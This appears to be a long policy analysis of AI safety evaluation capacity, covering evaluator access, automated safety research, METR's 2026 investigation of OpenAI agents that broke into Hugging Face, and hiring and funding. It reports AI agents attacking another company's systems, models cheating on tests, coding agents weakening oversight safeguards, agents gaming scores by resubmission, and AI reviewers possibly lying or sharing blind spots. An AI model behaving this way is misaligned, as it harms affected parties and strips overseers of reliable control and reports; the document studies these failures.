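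A law can require companies to hand over log files, but it cannot make employees candid enough to mention that a log leaves out important events. Staff may say less to someone who can fine their employer, and company lawyers may insist on attending every conversation. Voluntary pilots help evaluators and companies learn which records and conversations an evaluator needs before legislators write the requirements into law.

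The public also has to trust the government. Regulators can grow too close to an industry, and politicians can press them to suppress a finding. Slovic's students responded to a board that had legal power and members from outside the industry, which suggests giving the right of entry to more than one body.

### Earning trust ahead of time

Trust probably fades slowly while people keep working together, though it weakens when a contact leaves, as METR's contact at OpenAI did. The greater danger is losing it suddenly, because one leak or hidden conflict of interest can undo years of good conduct. Deception seems to do more lasting damage than poor performance. An evaluator should therefore spend money every year on security and on disclosing conflicts, even if nobody has complained.

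Trust builds when a well-run assessment leads to a larger one. But an evaluator that becomes very close to a company may lose the public's trust while gaining the company's. The evaluator can earn some trust from both by publishing the terms of each agreement, including refusals.

Money does little to shorten the time an evaluator needs to gain a company's trust. A little over two years passed between Apollo's work on o1 and its embedded pilot, and the access was in dispute within weeks. An evaluator that wants a company to open sensitive records should allow at least two years for smaller projects first. A legal right of entry could speed up access in a crisis, but only if legislators establish it beforehand and the government already has people who know what to look for.

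## Whether AI systems can supply the missing labor

Anyone who starts training as a safety researcher in late 2026 is unlikely to become senior before the end of 2030. If AI agents can do safety research by then, funders could rent them by the hour, and much of the money spent on training people would have been wasted.

AI agents can already cost far less per hour than human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix misbehavior in other models. They paid about $4 an hour to run each agent and $150 an hour for human researchers. They also suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people.

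The projected dates are close too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, which could also work on safety. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

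Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make the best case against relying on AI systems for this labor in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research and produce the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe. They argue that this could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research is hard to supervise, so its errors can go unnoticed.

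### Agents that do safety research

Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing ten kinds of misbehavior that public tests already measure, including deception and the disclosure of private information. For each, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that made a small open model behave better. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score based on three to five tests. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

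In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models too.

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the cost of the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

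The comparison gave the agents an advantage because they could try an idea, see its score and try again, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

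Researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten problems, so it can't show whether Sonnet 5's cheaper training left others unsolved.

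Agents have done much worse without a score to aim for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a trial in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and a result like this could be out of date within a year.

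### Measurements inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI can study far more tasks because its researchers use agents all day. Its November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finished a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

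OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The September report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones that matter most in safety research.

Agents with a 46% success rate save less than 46% of the work if people have to check every result and redo the failures. Suppose a team gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in total. If checking each result takes half an hour and the team redoes the 54 failures by hand, people still spend 212 hours. If each check takes an hour and a half, they spend 312 hours, which is more than the tasks would have taken without agents. People can often fix a failed attempt instead of starting again, which would save more time.

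Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

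METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The pace had risen to 1.9 times its old level, so AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

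Neither company's figures measure safety research separately, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. So OpenAI still wanted more people working on safety, even though it had some of the world's best agents.

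### If agents do 80% of the hours

Suppose a team of ten people has 15,000 working hours a year and each study takes 500 hours. Without agents, the team can do 30 studies a year. If agents take over 80% of the hours, each study needs only 100 hours from people, and the same team can do 150. Those 100 hours limit the team to five times as many studies as before, however fast or cheap the agents are.

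| Share of hours done by agents | Human hours per study | Most studies a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 500 | 30 |
| 50% | 250 | 60 |
| 80% | 100 | 150 |
| 95% | 25 | 600 |

Whether agents replace people therefore depends partly on how many studies are needed. If 30 are enough, two people with agents can do the work of ten. But if a crisis creates demand for 500, the team is still short of staff, and each person is worth five times as much as before.

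The limit is lower if only some people can do the remaining work. Suppose 50 of the 100 human hours per study require a senior researcher, and two of the ten staff are senior. Their 3,000 hours are enough for 60 studies, only twice the original number. The eight juniors would have work for only a quarter of their time.

The limit also assumes that people can't reduce the hours they spend on each study. Programmers at Anthropic seem to have made a similar reduction in their own work. They ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A commenter on an analysis of that figure by Kwa, who works at METR, pointed out that if tasks other than coding had taken half of people's time and remained a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled. Either people now spend less time on those tasks for each piece of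 code, or much of the extra code adds little. A safety team could similarly save time by checking less, but it would then miss more errors.

### Checking the results

A good test can show whether a training method reduced a known fault, so the capacity to check research isn't always scarce. Checking is harder when people disagree about what a result means. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can find where in a research project someone has gamed the result, and reports that current agents can't do this well enough.

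Agents can also make the same mistakes as the agents they check. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor and the agents were all the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. If that model doesn't classify a shortcut as cheating, the monitor won't report it, so the true rate could be higher.

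If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they are copies of one model, and half of what each misses comes from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 5%, and adding a thousand more copies would hardly lower that figure. Bowkis and colleagues warn about shared errors because AI agents may have the same weights (a model's internal numbers), training methods and data. They note that human researchers share biases too, but think errors in automated research will be harder to spot.

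The problem is worse if the model may be dishonest. An evaluator who asks one version of Claude whether another is safe has to know whether the first is trustworthy, and that may depend on the training the evaluator is trying to assess. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

Evaluators can partly avoid this circularity by using a model from another developer as the reviewer, although models trained on much of the same text may still share some blind spots. They can also plant known errors in a set of studies and count how many the reviewer finds. Finding 18 of 20 planted errors would justify some confidence in the reviewer, but only for the kinds of errors that people thought to plant.

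### Setting goals

Chen and colleagues tested whether human direction helped agents. They started 30 runs with an idea from a human researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which is fairly strong evidence that agents don't always need an expert to tell them what to try.

But in both groups, people had already decided which behavior counted as a failure and which tests would measure it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running alignment experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt writes that designing tests is often the hardest part of today's experimental research, but that for purposes of automation it belongs with the conceptual work. *Aligning Autoresearch* provides evidence for this view, since people still played a pivotal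 role when they created tests with agents, especially in coming up with ideas.

OpenAI also found in September that very little of its agents' output was high-level planning. That is weak evidence, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do their own planning.

People's advantage in setting goals may not last. METR found that the best model is now on the borderline of designing usable evaluations, which suggests that agents could soon do much of the drafting. Someone would still have to decide which dangers matter and how much risk to accept, but those decisions need few people and depend on values as well as skill.

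### Being believed

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had asked Claude to write the review, Claude might have raised the same point, but outsiders would have had less reason to trust its conclusion that the risk was low.

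AI evaluators could earn a reputation for credible results over time, especially if an independent body ran them and published their mistakes. This would be harder where their judgments relied on confidential company records, as most of METR's assessment of Anthropic did.

Even if people continue to demand human evaluators, a few may be enough. METR's assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The staff used AI mostly to analyze data and conducted the interviews themselves. The need for trust is therefore a better argument for a few independent organizations with long track records than for training thousands of researchers.

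### Effects on the six parts

AI labor replaces much of the routine work of trained people, such as writing code and running experiments. It also produces far more work that needs to be judged, so people who can design a fair test or find a hidden error become more valuable.

Organizations also become more valuable, although they may need fewer staff. When agents produce 150 methods in two days, someone has to decide which ones to examine further, keep the records and take responsibility for the conclusions.

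Agents make software cheaper to build but increase the need for computing power. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. Ten evaluators who each used that much on 250 days a year would spend $6 million a year on AI, far more than the price of $4 an hour suggests. They might also have to rent the agents from the company they were evaluating, which could give its own staff better models.

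Written knowledge becomes more useful because agents can read all of it. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents' score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so chance may explain some of the drop. Reliable summaries of the evidence also become more valuable as AI-written papers multiply.

AI replaces some of the help people get from their professional networks. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours because agents answer the questions. But an agent can't get an evaluator access to a company that has never met them, so personal introductions remain about as valuable as before. Colleagues who no longer ask each other for help may also have fewer chances to get acquainted.

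AI labor doesn't replace trust. An evaluator with a thousand AI agents still needs a company's permission to see the company's records, and it has more reason to show that its conclusions are its own.

### Skills worth teaching now

Agents already cheaply run standard experiments and propose training methods for well-measured problems, so teaching someone who will do only this work is a poor investment. Trainees still need some practice at it to develop their judgment.

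Training programs should spend more time teaching people to judge whether a test measures the right thing and to investigate results that look too good. Evaluators also need to know how to interview employees and handle confidential records. These skills are useful whether agents do half the research or 95% of it, but not if agents can do all of it and people trust them to.

Since nobody knows how long these skills will stay scarce, the safest investment is in people who can learn them quickly, such as experienced auditors and experimental scientists. Investing in a student who needs four years of training is riskier, but agents may shorten that time. A teacher could have agents produce fifty studies, plant errors in half of them and ask trainees to find the errors. Trainees would learn which ones they had missed the same day, much sooner than in real evaluations.

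## What happened when demand rose in 2026

In the second half of 2026, politicians, AI companies and the public suddenly wanted far more AI safety work. Training a senior evaluator takes years, so nearly everyone who led this work in those months had learned how to do it before demand rose.

### From July to November

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers proposed giving federal authorities the power to halt an AI model, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (July 23, 2026). Six House members from both parties also wanted developers to submit the most powerful models to outside auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

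That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing too fast for people to control. The figure comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article.

In September, an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew wide attention. Semafor reported growing support for a bipartisan Senate bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, one of the three speakers was METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had spent much of August investigating the Hugging Face incident.

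On September 29, a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the incident, and the next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president testified, and METR published the text as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

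Much of the new demand went to METR, which had about 35 staff at the start of August. Government bodies, companies and religious groups had asked it for help. The table lists some of what it did in the three months after finishing the investigation.

| Date | METR's work |
| --- | --- |
| August 26 | Report on the Hugging Face incident |
| September 22 | Summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before release |
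| September 30 | Senate testimony |
| October 6 | Article on how AI systems could cover up misbehavior |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that six METR employees are working in its offices |
| October 20 | Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report |
| November 5 | Assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving |
| November 20 | New measurements of AI agents' abilities |

In November METR also agreed to examine one of OpenAI's training runs. The six METR employees who were given access to Anthropic's internal AI tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) were about a sixth of METR's staff in August, so placing six people at each of five companies would have taken nearly everyone.

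### Six days on OpenAI's premises

METR published a plan for investigating such incidents on July 28 and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. METR sent Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as a contractor. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared four weeks after the agreement.

The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they told the company that their data had gaps, it invited them back for two more visits of about two days each. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and wrote. On the third they received a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have seen little more than a fifth of these.

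Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If the average was 2 million tokens and a person reads 20,000 an hour, reading them all once would take 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

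The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $22,000 per investigator for each day on site. That is about eleven times the daily pay at METR's highest advertised salary. OpenAI also raised their rate limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. The supply of AI labor could therefore grow within days, while the number of investigators stayed at three.

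The extra labor wasn't very reliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

The AI readers were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and could not rule out that the readers had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided part of this problem, but METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to run it on confidential records.

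### OpenAI's terms and the objections to them

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions in METR's plan, and OpenAI added the seventh. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack.

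METR took no payment and could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It also limited the report to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that it had noted in the report any other removals important to its conclusions.

Two experts quoted in Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, objected that everyone known to have examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

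Other critics objected to the investigators' connections. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

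METR's report is better evidence for the critics than the marriage is. The investigators wrote that they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Still, OpenAI gave the investigators more than it had first agreed to. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and had warned that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The investigators eventually spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and, by their own estimate, saw a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to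 ask OpenAI for data rather than search its systems directly, which is a serious weakness if a company has something to hide.

### What was ready and what was missing

METR could start work the day it reached an agreement because it had done similar work that spring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to private information about how each company used them. METR's plan for an investigation also gave both sides a draft to negotiate from.

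Ordinary security expertise was also available. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face had help from outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Such firms routinely investigate break-ins. Far fewer people had experience working out why an AI agent had decided to break in, which was the work METR and Redwood did.

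There had also been warnings. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, and it told OpenAI before the model's release. The finding was useful, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different model. Testing each new product would have missed that model because OpenAI had never meant to release it.

The most obvious gap was that nobody in government could send a qualified team into OpenAI, although several state attorneys general were interested in the case. The evaluators also had no spare investigators. METR had only a few experienced ones and would have struggled to staff a second investigation of the same size in August, and senators wanted to hear from the same people who were writing the reports.

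Companies outside the AI safety field could have done some of the work. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for its clients. But its head of AI told Axios that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out things like how often a model writes insecure code. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) also found many open questions about the science and independence of evaluation. More testing firms would have helped with routine checks sooner than with an investigation like the one at OpenAI.

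### Why METR couldn't simply hire more people

Business Insider visited METR's Berkeley office on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that she would ideally make the team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but there weren't enough suitable people. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage of people limited how many questions METR could study. Parikh would have liked the whole field to be ten times its size.

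A funder could easily have paid to double METR's staff, which supports what Barnes said about money. Paying 35 more people $503,000 each would cost about $17.6 million a year, less than an eighth of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

The salary is less generous than it looks, however. METR describes its base pay as "competitive with top AI labs", but those companies also give employees shares, which can be worth more than their salaries, and METR has none to offer. Some people who turned it down at $503,000 might have accepted two or three times as much, so METR's experience doesn't prove that money couldn't have solved the shortage. The shortage may also have arisen because METR was looking for an unusually rare kind of person, or because its hiring process was slow.

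Painter was more optimistic than Barnes. He told Business Insider that the field could grow very quickly once the industry agreed on rules or the government made them, because more AI company employees would then be willing to join METR. The two views are compatible, since clear rules could make skilled people want to work elsewhere long before they increased the number of skilled people.

### People who changed employers

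Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and announced two weeks later that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition leads every leading company to spend too little on safety. He doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

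His move did not increase the number of safety researchers. If METR tripled in size by hiring 70 people from company safety teams, the field would have as many researchers as before, and the companies would have lost the equivalent of about 12% of the technical researchers in the 2025 count. Some of those 70 would have been supervising junior researchers or fixing the faults that METR looks for.

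But a company researcher can't do an independent assessment of their own employer. If independent evaluators are the bottleneck, moving one person to METR can increase the amount of useful work even though the total number of researchers stays the same. Anthropic can afford to replace Benton. If it hires a physicist who is new to AI safety, the field gains a researcher once the newcomer has learned the job. If it hires from Apollo Research, another evaluator then has a vacancy to fill.

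Benton's knowledge of how Anthropic works is presumably valuable to METR, but some of it will be out of date within a year, and he probably can't share all of it. Critics can also point to his past job as another link between METR and a company it assesses. METR could reduce that problem by having him work on assessments of other companies at first, but that would waste some of what he knows.

METR can avoid draining other safety groups by recruiting from elsewhere in AI, and Barnes has written that she tries not to pull people away from other good work. By November 20, METR's staff included Rif A. Saurous, who had published machine learning research at Google for many years. He contributed to the new measurements that Kinniment and colleagues released that day. Hiring people like him is more likely to enlarge the field, since they already know how to do research and would otherwise probably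 be working on something other than safety.

### Government testers and the proposed laws

The US government already had a small testing center in the Commerce Department, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by November. Its staff faced a different problem from METR's. They had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A testing center can keep all its experts and still become less useful if people suspect politicians influence its findings.

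The UK AI Security Institute was in a better position, with a much larger technical staff than METR's and two years of experience with unreleased models. But the top salary it offered when it was growing fastest was less than half of METR's $503,000. It would struggle to outbid METR, let alone an AI company, for the same person.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

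The work that METR and others did in 2026 gives a rough idea of how many evaluators these laws would require. Anthropic hosted six people from METR, and OpenAI agreed to host six from Apollo. If the SAFE AI Act put six evaluators in each of five companies, it would require 30 in total.

METR's assessment of Anthropic occupied about two and a half people for eleven weeks. If each approval under the MONITOR Act took as much work, and the five companies together released 30 advanced models a year, the approvals would require about 825 person-weeks a year, or 18 full-time evaluators. If the FRONTIER Act's evaluations took half as much work per model, they would require about 9.

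These guesses cover only the core technical work. A regulator also needs lawyers, managers, security staff and specialists in subjects such as biology. If a law combined inspectors inside companies with approval before release, the regulator would need 48 evaluators and perhaps 96 people in total, which is close to the size of the UK institute's technical staff in 2025.

A government could easily afford this, but 48 experienced evaluators is more than METR's entire staff in August. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, about as long as the UK institute needed to build a team that could test an unreleased model, so the regulator could be ready in time if it started recruiting as soon as the law passed. If it spent the first year writing job descriptions and waiting for security clearances, it would probably have to hire METR's staff or depend on them as contractors.

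### How typical was 2026?

The demand spike came from a conspicuous incident at a company that had already worked with METR and agreed to give it access. The field would have faced a harder test of its preparedness if the evaluator had never worked with the company, if the company had refused access, or if two serious incidents had happened in the same month. A crisis over an AI-designed virus would have needed biologists and secure laboratories, and the Hugging Face investigation provides no evidence about either.

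METR also dominates the public record because it publishes a lot and reporters often interview its staff. Other evaluators may have found it easier to hire, or may have turned down work without announcing it. Barnes spoke within days of OpenAI's disclosure, too early to know how many company employees would later want to leave.

Five months is also too short to see the slower effects of the spike. Students who chose AI safety because of the news in July are still taking introductory courses. Some of them may be supervising others by 2031, if the interest and the money last.

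## When to build each part

A funder or government preparing for the next demand spike can't build everything at once, so it has to decide what to start first.

### The chance of being too late

Suppose demand spikes arrive at a constant rate of r a year. If r is 0.2, there is one every five years on average, though two could come in the same year. The chance of getting through a year without a spike is e^(−r), or 82%. Getting through three years takes that luck three times in a row, which happens 55% of the time. A part that takes three years to build therefore has a 45% chance of being too late. For a part with a lead time of L years:

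P(spike comes first) = 1 − e^(−rL)

With a lead time of three months, the chance that the part is late falls to 5%. Nobody knows the true value of r. A part with a three-year lead time would be late 14% of the time if r were 0.05 and 78% of the time if r were 0.5.

A funder who finishes a part early also has to maintain it. Without upkeep, a part that loses 20% of its remaining capacity each year has 80% left after one year and 33% after five.

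### Which parts come first

A funder can build a part now and maintain it, or wait for a spike and build it then. Waiting means going without the part for L years while people need it. If each of those years does v dollars of harm, waiting costs r·v·L a year on average. Building now costs C. After that, the funder pays d·C a year to replace what decays, and gives up the i·C a year that the money would have earned if invested. Building now is better if:

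r·v·L > (d + i)·C

So if two parts cost the same and are equally useful, the one with the longer lead time and slower decay should come first. The table assumes that r is 0.2, that investments earn 5% a year, that each part costs $5 million, and that each year without it causes $10 million of harm. The lead times are rough figures from earlier sections, and the decay rates are guesses.

| Part | Lead time | Chance the spike comes first | Yearly decay | Yearly cost of waiting | Yearly cost of being ready |
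| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior evaluators | 4 years | 55% | 10% | $8 million | $0.75 million |
| A team that can test an unreleased model | 2 years | 33% | 20% | $4 million | $1.25 million |
| A set of long test tasks | 6 months | 10% | 90% | $1 million | $4.75 million |
| Computing power | 1 week | 0.4% | 30% | $0.04 million | $1.75 million |

Based on these numbers, the funder should build the first two in advance and wait to build the others. The small group of task writers described earlier is an exception, since their skill outlasts the tasks. A law that gives inspectors a right of entry would also rank near the top, since it can take years to pass and costs little to keep.

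If spikes came only once in fifty years, senior evaluators would be the only part in the table worth having ready, and only barely. Short spikes also weaken the case for building early. If demand lasted only a year, waiting for senior evaluators would cost $2 million a year instead of $8 million. The penalty on haste strengthens the case for building early, because it makes a part more expensive to build during a crisis.

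### Where the rule fails

A part that compounds can move up the list even if its lead time is short. Compounding at a rate of g a year lowers the yearly cost of having the part ready to (d + i − g)·C. If decay (d) is 10%, investment returns (i) are 5% and growth (g) is 20%, that cost is negative, so the funder does better by owning the part than by investing the money, even if no spike ever comes. A good training program might grow fast enough for this, as long as there are enough senior people to supervise its graduates.

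The rule also treats each part separately, although some parts depend on others. Only an organization can earn a company's trust, and the organization needs experienced people. A country that started with none of these and built them one after another would need four years for the people, two for the organization and about two for the trust. The chance of a spike during those eight years is 80%. Ord calls this kind of dependence "serial depth", and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most. A funder also has to buy some computing power and test tasks now, although both are quick to get, because trainee evaluators need them for practice.

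Once a spike has begun, the order reverses and the quick parts come first. Suppose spikes last two years on average and end at a constant rate. A set of test tasks that takes six months to write has a 78% chance of being ready while demand lasts, but someone who needs four years to become a senior evaluator has only a 14% chance. The demand that rose in July 2026 may not be over, so funders now have reason to buy quick parts for this spike and start slow ones for the next. Public interest also makes it easier to find money and recruits for the slow ones.

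### Recruiting others or doing the work

Skilled people face a similar choice about their own time. Asya argues that many of the marginal hires at places like Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start organizations that bring people into the field, and would achieve more that way. A marginal hire is someone an employer would do without if its budget were slightly smaller.

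The reason is the multiplier argument. Someone could spend a few months on safety research, or spend them persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If the friend agrees, the field gains a whole career for a few months' work. The recruiter can then go back to research, having almost doubled their lifetime contribution.

This works only if talented people are willing to change careers when someone tries to persuade them, and if the recruiter's own research isn't too much better than the recruits'. Asya's evidence that people can be persuaded is the survey and career histories described earlier. Asya compares the two kinds of work by intuition and admits to having no rigorous method. Asya gave up technical grantmaking because capacity-building seemed several times as valuable, but thinks the opportunities in technical work have improved a lot since 2021.

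The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Fellows now far outnumber the senior people who could supervise them, so adding another recruiter of students probably helps less now than it did then. Programs for mid-career professionals, which Asya's team also wants to fund, look more promising.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Asya he didn't know how many marginal hires could found a good organization, but he thought those able to should strongly consider it. He was unsure whether Redwood, which does research, or MATS, which trains researchers, had the better approach.

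In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter called most current alignment work useless, and said the same of most work in any field. They thought people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand AI and what is at stake. This objection applies more to filling research posts than to recruiting. A recruiter who agrees would expect even ten times as much of this research to achieve very little, and so should look for writers and policy specialists.

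Another commenter guessed that half the people entering the field over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Asya replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year.

### Recruits who join AI companies

Some recruits end up making AI more powerful. A commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk. If those companies count as results of capacity-building, the commenter wrote, it has probably done much more harm than good so far. Habryka replied that the benefits must then be counted just as broadly, including a community with a long public record of worrying about AI. Asya largely agreed, and expects future recruits to speed AI up much less because AI now attracts so much money and talent anyway.

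Someone else gave an example with invented numbers, in which 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The equal split is probably too pessimistic about MATS. The commenter cited an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and control, and 1.4% in AI capabilities.

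The ratio may not be what matters, since the extra 500 capabilities researchers would also bring dangerous AI closer. If it were otherwise ten years away and progress were proportional to the number of researchers, it would arrive about six months sooner, but the larger safety field would still do 43% more work before then. In this example, recruiting helps even if half the recruits work on capabilities.

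But averages don't resolve the concern about founders, because one recruit who starts a leading AI company could have more effect than hundreds who join one. A commenter suggested judging programs by whether they put people in jobs that reward building more powerful AI or in jobs that reward helping others understand it accurately. By that test, a program that trains independent evaluators looks better than one that mainly supplies company research teams.

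### How direct work builds capacity

Research can attract and train people. Ord argued in 2014 that some early research was needed to find out whether a danger was credible, earn the respect of mainstream academics, and keep a movement going, because few people will stay with a cause that remains abstract for years. The more recent Hugging Face investigation answered questions about one attack and also gave three people experience that hardly anyone else has.

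Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Asya that the field does too little capacity-building. But he wants researchers to spend more of their time on it, and thinks research and capacity-building support each other.

If a senior researcher spends one day a week supervising two juniors for four years, that takes 0.8 years of research time. If one junior then leaves and the other becomes senior, the field has gained most of a career for less than a year's work, and nobody had to leave research to run a program. For people who are already good researchers, supervising looks better than leaving to run a program. Asya's advice better suits people whose main strengths are organizing and communicating.

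### Short and long timelines

People who expect AI to transform the world by 2028 should mostly use existing experts. They can move those experts to where they are most needed, negotiate access, run drills and help legislators write laws. Short courses are still worth funding if their graduates can be useful within a year, but a four-year apprenticeship isn't.

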